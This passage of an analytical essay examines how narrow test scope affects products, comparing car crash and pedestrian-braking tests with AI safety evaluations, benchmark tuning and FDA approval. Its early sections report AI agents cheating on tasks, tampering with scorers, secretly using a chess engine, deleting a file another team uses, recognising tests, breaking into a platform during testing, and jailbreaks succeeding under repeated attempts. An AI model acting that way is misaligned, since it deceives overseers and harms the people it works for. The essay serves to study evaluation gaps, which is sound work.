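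MLCommons gives its top grade to a system if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are unsafe, which is fewer than 12 in 12,000. The grade does not cover longer conversations, images or most of the world's languages, and MLCommons lists these among the areas that need more work. Leaving out longer conversations may be the most serious gap, because people in distress and people with bad intentions both tend to keep talking.

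The security company Gray Swan publishes tests in which attackers use tricks to get past a model's safeguards, sometimes over several turns. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site launched in December 2026, lists each model's chance of failing within one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher, but a determined attacker would clearly not stop after one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaker under sustained pressure.

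An average over attackers also hides differences in skill. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in its public contests, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people (26%) ever got past a safeguard, averaging 133 successes each. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks create a "false sense of security" because real attackers adapt. The argument is sound, although Gray Swan runs the contests that Zou recommends.

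### What a cheating rate can mean

The tracker has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Its most widely reported result is how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Gray Swan asks an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes a large file that another team is still using.

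The score is the average cheating rate over the 25 scenarios. It ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the test can tell the best models from the worst. It distinguishes models with similar scores less reliably. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its uncertainty range is 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0%.

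A model with an average cheating rate of 4% across 25 scenarios might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the other 24. If a company's work mostly resembled that one scenario, its agents would cheat most of the time. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, which would help such a company more than the average does.

The wording of a scenario can also change its result completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra learns that it is taking a test of "your ability to play chess" against a top chess program. The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, the model played five more games without using an engine and lost.

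Five games are too few to be sure the change is real, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of playing all five honestly. But if it is real, rewording one of 25 scenarios could move a model's average by four percentage points, which is as much as Claude Opus 5.5's whole score.

Evaluations can also leave out cheating that their detection methods miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for actions that go outside a test's permitted scope or break an explicit rule. It describes the rates it reports as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect whether a model uses one, without relying on a judge. This makes the count more reliable, but the program checks only for the planted loopholes and may miss a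 model that invents its own.

A test whose scenarios mostly involved fooling a scoring program would miss much of what users complain about. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as over-eagerness, 17% as destructive actions and only 6% as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to notice a deleted file than a faked result.

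Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Faisal cites supporting Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. A high cheating score is therefore a useful warning, but a low score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the model that now cheats least made forbidden attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI may have corrected this in the later version, or the two sets of scenarios may measure different things.

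### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

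If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured success rate can be wrong even for situations identical to the tested ones. Adding scenarios will not correct the rate unless the model takes them for real use. This problem is different from a narrow scope, since the earlier formula for the overall success rate depends on the test at least measuring performance on the cases inside its scope. A car, by contrast, brakes the same way whether or not it is being tested, unless someone has programmed it to recognise the test.

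### How developers defend the gaps

Developers argue that coverage has to come in stages. OpenAI's framework covers every major model the company plans to release, as well as much more capable agents, including some that only its staff use. Smaller models derived from one that did not reach the High threshold usually need no further safety measures. The framework covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk.

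Those forecasts can be wrong. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had also written that companies should be required to document the safety of the most advanced training runs before continuing them.

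Starting with the most serious and best understood risks is sensible when staff are scarce. But OpenAI's Research Categories have no dates, whereas NHTSA's roadmap gives a year for each postponed test, so the public can see when the agency is late.

There are better reasons to keep individual test questions secret than to keep a test's scope secret. A published test on biological weapons could show which steps matter, and Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that models do not learn them in training. A developer could avoid both problems and still publish how many questions it asked, on which subjects, in which languages and over how many turns. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, but it may redact or summarise the details. Outside evaluators could check the withheld details in private. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an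 arrangement from November 2026 under which METR and three other organisations work on the company's premises, with rules on the scope of their work and on publication.

Evaluations can also leave out risks because time is short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments on when and how often to test as a feature that developers' policies share. OpenAI now releases models more often, so it relies on automated tests that it can run on each one. It carries out slower investigations, such as laboratory studies with human volunteers, when its safety group asks for them. The group may clear a model without any such investigation if the automated test results raise no concerns.

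Suppose the automated tests flag 90% of dangerous models, and a slow investigation correctly identifies 95% of the dangerous models it examines. If the investigation examines only flagged models, the two together catch 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of dangerous models. However thorough the investigation becomes, the total cannot exceed 90%. OpenAI also plans periodic investigations to check that its automated tests work. To find out how many dangerous models the tests miss, OpenAI would have to investigate some models that the tests had cleared.

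## Do engineers neglect what is not tested?

Engineers know which cases a test excludes and may put less work into them. If they do, the choice of scope changes how products perform, as well as how much buyers learn about them. The earlier formula for the overall success rate leaves out this effect because it treats p_out, the success rate on excluded cases, as a fixed number.

### A worker with two tasks

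Economists have a standard model of this problem, set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), in which a worker has several tasks and the employer cannot measure some of them. One of the paper's examples is a plan to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

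In a simple numerical version, an engineering team puts effort t1 into tested situations and t2 into untested ones, at a cost of

½(t1² + t2²) + k·t1·t2

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The number k measures how work on one task changes the cost of work on the other. It is positive if that cost rises, perhaps because both tasks need the same engineers in the same few months. The team gains α from each unit of tested effort, through star ratings, awards and sales. It gains β from each unit of untested effort, through its own motives, such as professional pride or fear of lawsuits.

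The team keeps adding effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, so α = t1 + k·t2 and β = t2 + k·t1. Solving these two equations gives the untested effort:

t2 = (β − kα)/(1 − k²)

With β fixed at 1, the untested effort is:

| | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| k = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = −0.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

When k is 0.5, doubling the reward ends all work on untested cases, although the team cares about them as much as before. When k is negative, a higher reward increases untested work, because work on one task makes the other easier. For example, a better camera that a carmaker fits for a daytime test may also help at night. When k is zero, the reward has no effect on untested work, but tested cases still get more effort than untested ones, twice as much at α = 2.

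A test may therefore lead engineers to put less effort into untested crashes, or it may leave that effort unchanged. People in those crashes lack protection either way, but they would be better off without the test only if it reduces that effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's usual remedy is to weaken the reward for tested effort. Suppose a unit of tested effort is worth 2 to the public and a unit of untested effort is worth 1. If k is 0.5 and the measurement is exact, the best reward is 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, instead of 2. In an extreme case, where the worker can switch effort freely between the tasks and the unmeasured one is essential, they find that the employer should pay a fixed wage regardless of the measurement.

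They also point out that giving the tasks to different workers reduces the problem. A carmaker can hire a second team, so k may well be smaller for carmakers than for teachers. A rating programme can also start measuring the other task, an option the model excludes.

### The same crash on the other side

In 2012, IIHS began driving cars at 40 mph (64 km/h) into a barrier that overlaps only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side. This "small overlap" test imitates a front corner of the car hitting a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The test is hard because the barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs a frontal crash. Most models had earned good ratings for years in an older test with a 40% overlap, but most at first did poorly in the new one. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating.

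IIHS tested only the driver's side because every car has a driver but not every car has a passenger. It even encouraged manufacturers to start with that side if this let them improve more models quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports what happened when the institute crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger side. All seven had good ratings on the driver's side. The last column compares intrusion, which is how far the structure pushes into the occupant's space:

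| Model | Passenger-side rating | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | good | slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | acceptable | virtually the same |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | acceptable | slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | acceptable | substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | marginal | substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | marginal | 10 inches (25 cm) more |
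| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | poor | 13 inches (33 cm) more |

The RAV4's door came open, and the Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely. When engineers removed the bumper covers, only those two looked different on the left and right. IIHS suspects that the makers of the Forester and the CX-5 used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, a difference that nobody could see from outside.

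Most untested cases are also harder than the tested ones, so a poor result could come from difficulty or from neglect. A steeply placed hip cup, for instance, is both harder and untested. A mirror-image crash on a car's right side, however, is nearly as difficult as the tested crash on the left, because the speed, barrier and overlap are the same. The manufacturer has also already solved the problem on the left. If the right side does much worse, the most likely reason is that the manufacturer didn't apply the solution there.

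However, cars are not perfectly symmetrical, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's footwell. IIHS thinks normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but neither explanation could plausibly account for a 13-inch difference. The ratings also exaggerate the gap, because a car with the top rating on one side cannot do better on the other. The intrusion figures are better evidence, and they show that four of the seven cars had a substantially weaker passenger side.

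IIHS also ran the older 40% overlap test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. If manufacturers had favoured the driver for the same reason that IIHS did, the passenger side should have been weaker in that test too. Laboratories in countries that drive on the left run the 40% test with the driver on the right, so a model sold worldwide is tested on both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but it is hard to see what other than this difference in testing would make the RAV4 protect the driver and passenger equally in one frontal crash and so unequally in the other.

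These results don't show that the test made passengers less safe, because IIHS compared the two sides of the same cars, not new cars with old ones. The manufacturers probably strengthened the driver's side and left the passenger side unchanged, which would make k about zero. Crashing the passenger side of a RAV4 designed before 2012 would have settled the question. Still, passengers lacked protection that the manufacturers knew how to provide, and more than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in US frontal crashes in 2014.

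### What changed when the passenger side counted

IIHS started rating the passenger side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. According to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), none of the 13 cars had a poor or marginal structure. The largest difference it describes between the two sides was 4 inches, in the Mazda 6. The main remaining problem was the airbags. In the two cars with marginal ratings, the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the front airbag and hit the dashboard.

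These were midsize cars and the earlier seven were small SUVs, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show what changed over time. The first ratings also came only 16 months after IIHS had published its research. That is little time to redesign a car's body, and some of these cars may have been sound all along. IIHS gives the manufacturers more credit for the airbags. Many cars had improved airbags that seemed designed for the new test and for an angled crash test that the US government was considering. The Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year.

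Small SUVs are a closer comparison. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018) reports that five of the next seven earned good ratings, compared with one of seven in 2016. If nothing had changed, an improvement that large would happen by chance about one time in 20. The two groups contained different models, but the improvement fits the theory, and manufacturers clearly could build a strong passenger side once they had a reason to.

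### Where pedestrian braking helps and where it does not

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without pedestrian braking among models that offered it as an option. The analysis covered nearly 1,500 crashes and allowed for the drivers' age and sex and the quality of the headlights. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. For nearly 650 of the crashes, police records also gave the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing, and IIHS reports these results:

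| Situation | Change in the odds of hitting a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | −33% |
| Night, without lighting | none |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | −32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | −34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | none |
| Car turning | none |

At the time, IIHS rated pedestrian braking only by day, in cars driving straight ahead at moderate speeds. The system had no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night, at higher speeds or in turns, all of which the ratings left out. But the ratings also left out lit roads at night, where the benefit was as large as by day. Difficulty explains this pattern better than neglect does, because a camera needs light, a fast car has to detect people from further away, and a turning car has to detect people to the side.

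Difficulty does not explain everything, though, because cars with similar equipment performed very differently. When IIHS tested eight small SUVs in full darkness, the best two used both a camera and radar, but three others with both did no better than the two that had only cameras. Headlights did not explain the results either. The two worst cars on low beams had good headlights, and the Toyota C-HR beat every other car on low beams even when fitted with poor ones. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to software, which a manufacturer can improve without waiting for a new sensor.

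The first official night ratings, in August 2022, were just as uneven. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Few Vehicles Excel in New Nighttime Pedestrian Autobrake Test* (2022) reports that four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned only a basic rating or no credit. Some of the vehicles without credit barely slowed before hitting the dummy, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. One of the four top-rated vehicles was the 2022 Toyota Camry, an ordinary family car with the system as standard, so the technology was already available outside luxury cars.

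The Camry also shows that a manufacturer may improve without an IIHS rating. A 2019 Camry hit the dummy at full speed in all four of AAA's night runs. IIHS announced its plans for a night rating in February 2022, when the 2022 model was already on sale. Toyota may have acted on its own motives (the β of the model) or in response to night tests in other countries.

Swedish crash records are somewhat more encouraging about the dark. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) compared cars with and without pedestrian braking. They did not know how far each car had been driven, so they compared how many pedestrians each group hit with how often its cars were struck from behind, which pedestrian braking should not affect. Cars with the system hit 438 pedestrians and were struck from behind 1,361 times, a ratio of 0.322. Cars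 without it hit 1,690 pedestrians and were struck from behind 4,206 times, a ratio of 0.402. The estimated benefit is the 19.9% difference between the two ratios.

In darkness, the estimate was 17%, with a margin of error of 18 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or larger than in daylight. This does not necessarily contradict the IIHS study, because the Swedish darkness category does not separate lit roads from unlit ones.

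### Clothing, cones and a steady hand

Clothing is a better test of neglect than darkness, because reflective material is meant to make a person easier to see. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports that in 167 trials of the IIHS clothing tests, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2%. The Honda did not respond to the dummy when it wore either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips.

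The Mazda's results were stranger. On an unlit road, it slowed by 30% before reaching a dummy in black and by 53% before reaching one in the jacket. Under the brightest streetlights, the jacket made things worse, and the car slowed by 84% for the dummy in black but 62% for the one in the jacket. Kidd and Spivey suggest that both cars didn't respond to the strips because their systems detected separate pieces rather than a person.

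They also warn that standard dummies may encourage "narrow design" of the detection software. Their results are consistent with that but do not establish it. The Forester's performance shows that a production car could handle the clothing, but software can also fail on unusual clothing because its developers had few examples of it, even if they were not designing for a test. The Forester had also earned a higher night-time rating than the CR-V in IIHS's standard test, so in this pair, at least, the car with the higher rating also did better with clothing that the rating did not cover.

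AAA's four newer cars differed just as much. At night, with the dummy in its standard clothes, they avoided it in the following numbers of runs:

| Model | 2019 version | 2024 or 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

AAA then dressed the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear. The Camry still stopped every time. The Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs, although by day it stopped every time for the dummy in the same clothes, with nearly 3 metres to spare. Five runs is a small sample, and the Accord was unreliable at night anyway. But the CR-V, another Honda, failed in the same way in a different laboratory, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

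Euro NCAP's laboratories also tested systems with speed bumps, a second pedestrian and someone jogging on the spot, in addition to the traffic cones and parked car that made some systems brake far less. Palao and colleagues report that changes in how the pedestrian or other target moved generally worsened performance more than changes in what was visible to the car.

The laboratories also made the car weave gently, by about 20 or 40 centimetres, where a steering robot would normally hold it straight. A braking system may switch off when it detects steering, because steering can mean that the driver is avoiding the obstacle. An engineer who tunes that rule using a steering robot could make it so sensitive that an ordinary driver's small corrections switch the braking off. Robustness-layer tests with a human-like driver can expose such tuning.

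A few cones do not change the braking distance or hide a pedestrian who is in full view, so neglect is more plausible here than on a dark road. The scene is still not equivalent to one without cones, because each added object gives the software something else to classify. Palao and colleagues consider it too early to draw strong conclusions about which kinds of variation matter most, and they expect some loss of performance as scenes become more demanding.

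Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* quotes Adriano Palao, the study's lead author and a Euro NCAP manager, as saying more bluntly in an interview that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests". Palao said others had a consistent approach that worked for real roads. Palao has seen far more test results than outsiders, but the article names no manufacturers, and Euro NCAP was promoting new rules to deal with the problem. Engineers can also tune a system to a test unintentionally if they use the test's scenarios to check each new version.

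### How fast do cars improve when a test changes?

In most of these tests, failures reflect a mix of difficulty and neglect. The speed of improvement can help separate the two. If cars fail a new test but most pass within a year without new kinds of sensors, the problem was probably not very difficult and manufacturers had lacked a reason to solve it.

Braking for vehicles ahead comes close to this. IIHS used to test it at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), with a car in the middle of the lane as the obstacle. Auto Connected Car News' *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025) reports that IIHS ended that test in 2022, when nearly every vehicle earned the top rating. The replacement test runs at 31 to 43 mph (50 to 69 km/h), and its obstacles include a motorcycle and a semitrailer.

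Only three of the first ten small SUVs did well in the new test in April 2024. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The later group included other kinds of vehicle, so the rise from 30% to 73% is only a rough measure of improvement. Some manufacturers must also have had better systems in development before the test began. But ten months is very little time in the car industry, and such a fast improvement is easier to explain if much of the earlier weakness came from neglect.

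### Do the benefits spread to untested crashes?

Crash records show that carmakers have improved much more than their test scores, which weakens the case against testing. IIHS (2025) found that drivers of cars rated good in its original side test were 70% less likely to die in left-side crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. For the 40% overlap test, the risk was 46% lower in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle. Good-rated cars may be newer or have more careful owners, which could explain part of these differences, but probably not most of the 70% reduction.

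It is harder to tell whether the benefits spread to other crashes. A good rating in the driver-side small overlap test is associated with a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes overall. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of frontal deaths (an invented share) and the test had no effect on other frontal crashes, deaths in small overlap crashes would have to fall by 48% to produce that 12%. A reduction that large is possible, so the 12% figure does not prove that the benefit spread. If the reduction were smaller, some of the benefit must have come from other frontal crashes.

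The equipment is clearer evidence. The side test led manufacturers to make side-curtain airbags standard, and those airbags then helped protect people in small overlap crashes, although many had to be longer. In the model, this is a negative k, because spending on one test made it cheaper to do well in a different crash.

Pedestrian braking may have spread in the same way. When IIHS made it a condition of its awards in 2019, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered the system. Two years later, nearly nine in ten did. The daylight test thus helped put cameras and software into cars that also drive at night, when the system worked as well on lit roads as it did by day. In Sweden, cars with the system hit 34% fewer pedestrians in rain, fog or snow, with a margin of error of 21 points. The standard track tests take place in dry weather, so the system helped in conditions they exclude.

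That benefit also affects how to interpret a test with a narrow scope. A car that passes only in the dry may still be of some use in the wet. The Swedish result suggests that p_out is well above zero for rain, though it does not show that every car copes equally well.

Braking for other vehicles has continued to improve too. MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) reports that cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes in a US study by NHTSA and carmakers that covered 98 million vehicles. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* gives the reduction as 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. By 2022, nearly every vehicle had the top rating in the old low-speed test, so carmakers cannot have kept improving braking only to raise their scores.

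The same study found that frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, fell by only 9%. IIHS has rated braking for vehicles since 2013 and for pedestrians since 2019, so the gap could reflect six fewer years of pressure on carmakers. It could also arise because people are smaller than cars and change direction more suddenly.

Real benefits are also far below predictions. Amin and colleagues cite simulations in which pedestrian braking reduced the risk of death by 84% to 87%, but they found about 20% fewer real crashes. Deaths and crashes are different measures, but a system that prevented most deaths should also make the remaining crashes less severe, and they found no reduction in severity. They suggest that these systems either avoid the crash completely or do not brake at all. They also suggest that real crashes may differ from the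 ones engineers used to develop the systems, as we would expect if engineers neglected untested cases.

### Tuning to AI leaderboards

AI developers can tune a model to a test much faster than a carmaker can redesign a car body, and public leaderboards give them a strong reason to do so. The memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified are an extreme case of such tuning. To tell whether a model scores lower on new questions because it was tuned to the old ones or because the new ones are harder, researchers need new questions of equal difficulty, which would serve the same purpose as the passenger-side crash test.

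In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new questions to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and checked that humans found the two sets equally hard. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, and a few families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even models that had apparently seen the old questions could solve many of the new ones, so a large part of their skill was real.

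Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had been competing on for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. If the drop had come from tuning programs to the old images, the newest programs should have lost the most accuracy, since their developers had had the longest to adapt. Instead, the newest programs lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed.

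Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, has given developers more room for tuning. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second, but the ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had adapted for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the release.

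Trying many versions raises the best score even if no version is better than the others. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A fresh round of votes on the winning version would remove this error, but not the effect of training a model to please the site's voters.

Singh and colleagues measured that effect by training copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on a test that imitates Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, did not improve.

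## What do buyers and the public take a passing result to mean?

Engineers can read a test protocol, but buyers usually see only the stars, approval or score. If they think the result covers situations the test left out, they may choose the wrong product or rely on one when they shouldn't. Commentators often assume that people misread labels this way, but researchers have examined this mainly for medicines, less for cars and hardly at all for AI.

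### What five stars mean on an American car

NHTSA rates cars from one to five stars for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers, and combines these into an overall rating. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2022) explains that the stars compare a car's injury risk with that of an average vehicle. A car gets five stars overall if its combined risk is below about two-thirds of the average. A car at 60% of the average risk and another at 30% therefore both get five stars, although by NHTSA's measure the second is half as likely to injure its occupants.

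The overall rating leaves out automatic braking. NHTSA instead puts a check mark on its website if a car has a system that meets the agency's criteria. The law firm Varnum, in *NHTSA seeks comments on updating 5-Star Safety Ratings program*, notes that the agency has not yet added this information to the window sticker that buyers see at the dealer's.

The frontal rating compares only cars of similar weight, which NHTSA takes to mean within 250 pounds (113 kg) of each other. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph (56 km/h), which is much like hitting an identical car coming the other way at the same speed. Real cars often hit heavier or lighter ones. Suppose two cars of mass m1 and m2, each doing 35 mph, collide head-on and stay locked together. The first car's speed changes by

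70 × m2/(m1 + m2) mph

If two cars of equal mass collide head-on at 35 mph each, each car's speed changes by 35 mph, as in the test. If one car weighs 3,000 pounds and the other 5,000, the change is 44 mph for the lighter car and 26 mph for the heavier one. A light car with five stars may therefore protect its occupants less well in that crash than a heavy car with four.

### Tesla's claim to the lowest risk of injury

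On 7 October 2018, Tesla wrote in a blog post that NHTSA's tests gave its Model 3 the lowest probability of injury of any car the agency had ever tested. Ten days later, NHTSA's chief counsel sent Tesla a cease-and-desist letter. CNN's *Tesla calls Model 3 the safest car ever tested* (2019) reports that the counsel argued that neither the frontal crash results nor the overall scores could show whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star cars. The Drive's *NHTSA wants Tesla to stop telling customers misleading safety information* reports that NHTSA also objected to comparisons between cars whose weights differed by more than 250 pounds. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), the agency said it would ask for an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising.

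Tesla kept the claim on its website. Tesla Motors Club's *NHTSA says Tesla made false safety claims* (2019) quotes Tesla's reply that it had given consumers "fair and objective information" for comparing five-star cars.

Tesla had a point, because five-star cars can differ a great deal in ways the rating doesn't show. But it used an average over a few crash tests to rank every car NHTSA had tested, including much heavier ones. NHTSA usually crashes only one car of each model in each test, so chance could also account for a small lead. Comparing cars of different weights is less of a problem for side crashes and rollovers, where NHTSA allows it.

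NHTSA's *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage* bars carmakers from claiming more than five stars or a "double" five-star rating, and requires them to make clear that five stars for frontal crashes is not the overall score. These rules reflect what the agency fears buyers will misunderstand, but finding out what buyers actually misunderstand requires asking them.

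### What car buyers told NHTSA's researchers

Most published studies of the US label are old and small. In NHTSA (2009), researchers held focus groups with 51 likely car buyers in Los Angeles, Boston and Atlanta. A large majority recognised the stars, but most thought that insurers or carmakers ran the tests, and few knew what the tests involved. Many did not understand how a car with five stars for frontal crashes and four for rollover could have only two overall. A few in each group were unsure whether the side rating applied to the driver's side or the passenger's.

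A year earlier, most participants in four focus groups run by NHTSA's contractor in Baltimore and Richmond understood that the stars compare cars in the same weight class, which commentators might not expect. They still wanted to know the speed of the crash and the size of the cars involved.

In 2008, those groups also compared ways of showing which crash-prevention features a car has, and Strat@comm's *QuickQuery and Focus Groups Final Report* (2021) gives the results. People liked a single check mark, or the words "standard" and "optional". They strongly disliked multiple check marks, stars and grades from A to D, because they could not tell whether extra marks meant a feature was present or that it was better. Only one of 33 participants disagreed that the symbols in the version with words were easy to understand, compared with 23 for the least popular design.

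This research gives limited support to NHTSA's use of check marks. The researchers asked whether people found the marks easy to understand, but did not check whether people understood them correctly. In 2008, a mark meant only that a car had a feature. Today it also means that the feature passed a test, and the research does not show whether buyers know that or which conditions they think the test covered.

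In 2022, NHTSA worried that if it gave stars for driver assistance, buyers might prefer a car with no rating to a car with one star, even though the one-star car had extra protection. The agency had no survey to support this concern. It has since planned nine interviews and a survey of 1,000 people about a new window label, according to PolicyRisk's *Rate Your Car Sticker*. In Europe, Euro NCAP (2025) says it changed several tests after consumer feedback, but the feedback it describes was about irritating warnings and missing buttons, not the meaning of its stars.

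### Do drivers rely on assistance beyond its limits?

Surveys suggest that many drivers do not know the limits of their cars' systems. In a survey published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2018, nearly 80% of owners of cars with blind-spot monitoring either did not know its limitations or overestimated it, for example by thinking it reliably detects cyclists and pedestrians. About a quarter of those who used blind-spot or rear cross-traffic systems were comfortable relying on them without looking for themselves.

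In 2022, IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It found that 53% of people with GM's Super Cruise, 42% with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, though none of these cars can drive itself.

Test results may have little to do with this. In an earlier IIHS survey, about 2,000 drivers heard only the names of five such systems. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Advertising and months of uneventful driving could have a similar effect.

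No published experiment appears to have tested whether drivers who are shown a braking system's rating drive less carefully in the dark or the rain than drivers who are not, so it is only a guess that good ratings make people careless outside the tested conditions.

### What patients and doctors read into FDA approval

Patients value the FDA's approval of medical AI. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash. FDA approval raised the chance that people chose a visit by 11 percentage points. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, had the same effect. Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, found that 67% of the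 982 adults they surveyed considered FDA approval of an AI tool for diabetic retinopathy important.

In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, researchers asked cancer patients what they thought approval showed, which neither of the other studies did. Many took it to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is about right. Others thought it meant that a drug "helps most people" or beats the usual treatment, but the FDA requires neither.

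Doctors make similar mistakes. Cardiovascular Business' *Survey finds most physicians do not understand FDA approval process* reports that 73% of the physicians in a 2016 study wrongly believed an approved drug had to be as effective as drugs already on sale. Pharmacists did better in *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, where 58% got this point right. But fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually well informed.

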